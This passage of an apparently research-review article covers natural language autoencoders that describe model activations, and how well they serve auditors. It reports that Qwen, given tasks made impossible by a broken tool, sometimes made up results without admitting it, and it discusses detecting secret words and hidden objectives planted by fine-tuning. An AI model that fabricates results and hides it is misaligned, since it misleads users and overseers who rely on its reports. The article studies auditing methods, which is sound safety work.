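The researchers take this as a sign that Qwen's activations contain information that Qwen can't report when asked. But the verbalizer may have learned to make these inferences from its warm start, which used example descriptions written by the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when given only the text, so the text does contain clues that a more capable model can use.

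The model that writes feature labels is usually much stronger than Qwen3-8B, so it may get more information from a passage itself than from a smaller model's descriptions of it.

### Averaging before or after describing

One way to cut the cost of describing many positions is to average the activations first and describe the average once. Bazzani and Mossing averaged over windows of $w$ neighbouring tokens, after rescaling each activation to length one:

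$$\bar{h}^{(w)}(t) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=0}^{w-1}\frac{h(t-i)}{\|h(t-i)\|}$$

Suppose a signal has length 0.2 in an activation, and the rest of the activation has length 0.98 and points in an unrelated direction at each position. In an average over 16 positions, the unrelated parts partly cancel, leaving a length of about 0.25. If the signal is present at all 16 positions, its length stays at 0.2, nearly as large as the rest. If it is present at only one position, its length shrinks to 0.0125, and it is harder to detect than it was in the single activation.

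The experiments found both patterns. In models with a secret word, descriptions named the word far more often at the start of the model's reply than anywhere else, and wider windows made the word steadily harder to recover. The researchers also gave Qwen clerical tasks that were impossible because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it made up a result without admitting it. Descriptions from anywhere in the invented passage were about equally likely to refer to the invention, with phrases like "mock license records". Wider windows made these references more common until the window extended beyond the passage, and then less common.

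An ordinary NLA is not trained on averages, which may be part of the problem. When the researchers included averages over 4 to 256 positions in a quarter of the training examples, the NLA got better at recovering secret words from wide windows.

To label a feature, one could average activations from many positions where it is active and describe the result. The feature is present at every position, so it should remain in the average, along with anything that usually accompanies it. But this would give one description instead of 200, with no count to show how widely the label applies. If a feature responds to both cricket and tax, separate descriptions could reveal the two groups, while a description of the average might mention only one or an odd mixture. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches on features.

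### Training against false claims

Audits would be easier if the descriptions contained fewer false claims. Bazzani and Mossing trained their NLAs for 50 more steps to address this. During these steps, Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the source text and four possible continuations. Accurate, specific claims raised the reward and false ones lowered it. The descriptions became substantially more accurate, and most other test results stayed about the same.

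One exception was that the NLAs became less likely to mention a concept the researchers had added to the activations by steering. This side effect is worrying for auditing, because the model represents the added concept even though the text doesn't contain it. A judge that checks claims against the text gives the verbalizer no credit for reporting such a concept. The researchers told the judge to ignore claims it couldn't check, including those about the model's inner state, so the training doesn't make those claims more reliable either.

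The descriptions also became slightly vaguer, with their average vagueness rating rising from 3.2 to 3.6. An earlier attempt, which penalised false claims throughout training, had made them much vaguer. Given a list of music genres, an ordinary NLA described an indie music blog in Washington DC, while the penalised one produced "Music listing involving release or artist context". The second description is less likely to be false, but it is too vague to help much in labelling a feature.

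### Predicting what would change the behaviour

Auditors often want to know why a model did something, and the evidence for this use is much less encouraging. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built CHIVE, a system that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short function that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameter names had caused the mistake. When CHIVE changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

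Such experiments provide a test with known answers. The researchers gave a language model a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use an interpretability tool up to five times. With the NLA, they could get descriptions of up to 32 positions each time. With the SAE, they got the labels of the 15 most active features at each position. These are the AUCs on 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma 3 27B:

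| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions significantly worse. Allowing more tool calls or more positions didn't change the result for Opus.

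The descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and what the edit would change, but almost never connected them. In a sample of 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA descriptions explicitly named the cause for only three (0.6%). Weaker clues appeared for 47% of the edits that changed the behaviour and 30% of those that didn't. But the transcript already contained most of this information, and adding the clues to a prediction based on the transcript raised the AUC by only 0.001.

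Themes repeated across descriptions could also mislead the predictor. In one case, Gemma filled in the name of a Twitch streamer, "xqc", that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default settings of an unrelated tool. The descriptions kept referring to famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had generated the name itself and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, the predictor had slightly favoured the right answer.

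This seems to conflict with the successes on secret words and hidden objectives. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that those cases are easier because narrow fine-tuning leaves something in the activations that is unrelated to the text, such as the word "moon" in a conversation about something else. An auditor only has to notice it. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually part of the prompt, so the auditor has to distinguish it from everything else there.

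They also question how much the NLA contributed to the language-switching case. They described the behaviour to older Claude models, which couldn't have known about the NLA study, and asked for five possible causes. The right kind of faulty training data was among the first three guesses in all ten attempts by Opus 4.1 and six of ten by Opus 4.5. The people who wrote the description already knew the cause, which may have made guessing easier. A list of guesses also doesn't show which one is right, whereas the early mentions of Russian were a reason to take the training-data explanation seriously.

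One explanation for the failure in the CHIVE tests is that activations contain little information about what would have happened under a different prompt. A smaller experiment suggests that this is at most part of the answer. Sood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, put survey questions to two small models with and without some pressure towards one answer, such as a claim that most people had chosen it. A classifier based on word counts then tried to recover three facts from the NLA descriptions:

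| Fact | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Which answer the pressure favoured | 0.81–0.92 |
| Which answer the model gave | at least 0.98 |
| Whether the pressure changed the answer | 0.58–0.60 |

The word counts predicted what the model answered very well, but predicted why it gave that answer barely better than chance. For one kind of pressure, a linear probe trained on the same activations scored 0.86 at predicting why, compared with 0.58 for the descriptions, so the activations contained relevant information that the descriptions left out. For another kind, the probe's advantage was much smaller (0.68 compared with 0.60).

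Sood also tested whether a language model could replace the word counts. The model saw pairs of descriptions and had to pick the one from a case where the pressure had worked. Even with a unique word planted in every correct description, it was right only 43% of the time for one NLA and 70.5% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. The test's design may partly explain this, because a model that sees one pair at a time can notice the word without knowing which answer it indicates. A word count over all the descriptions, labelled by outcome, would have found the word.
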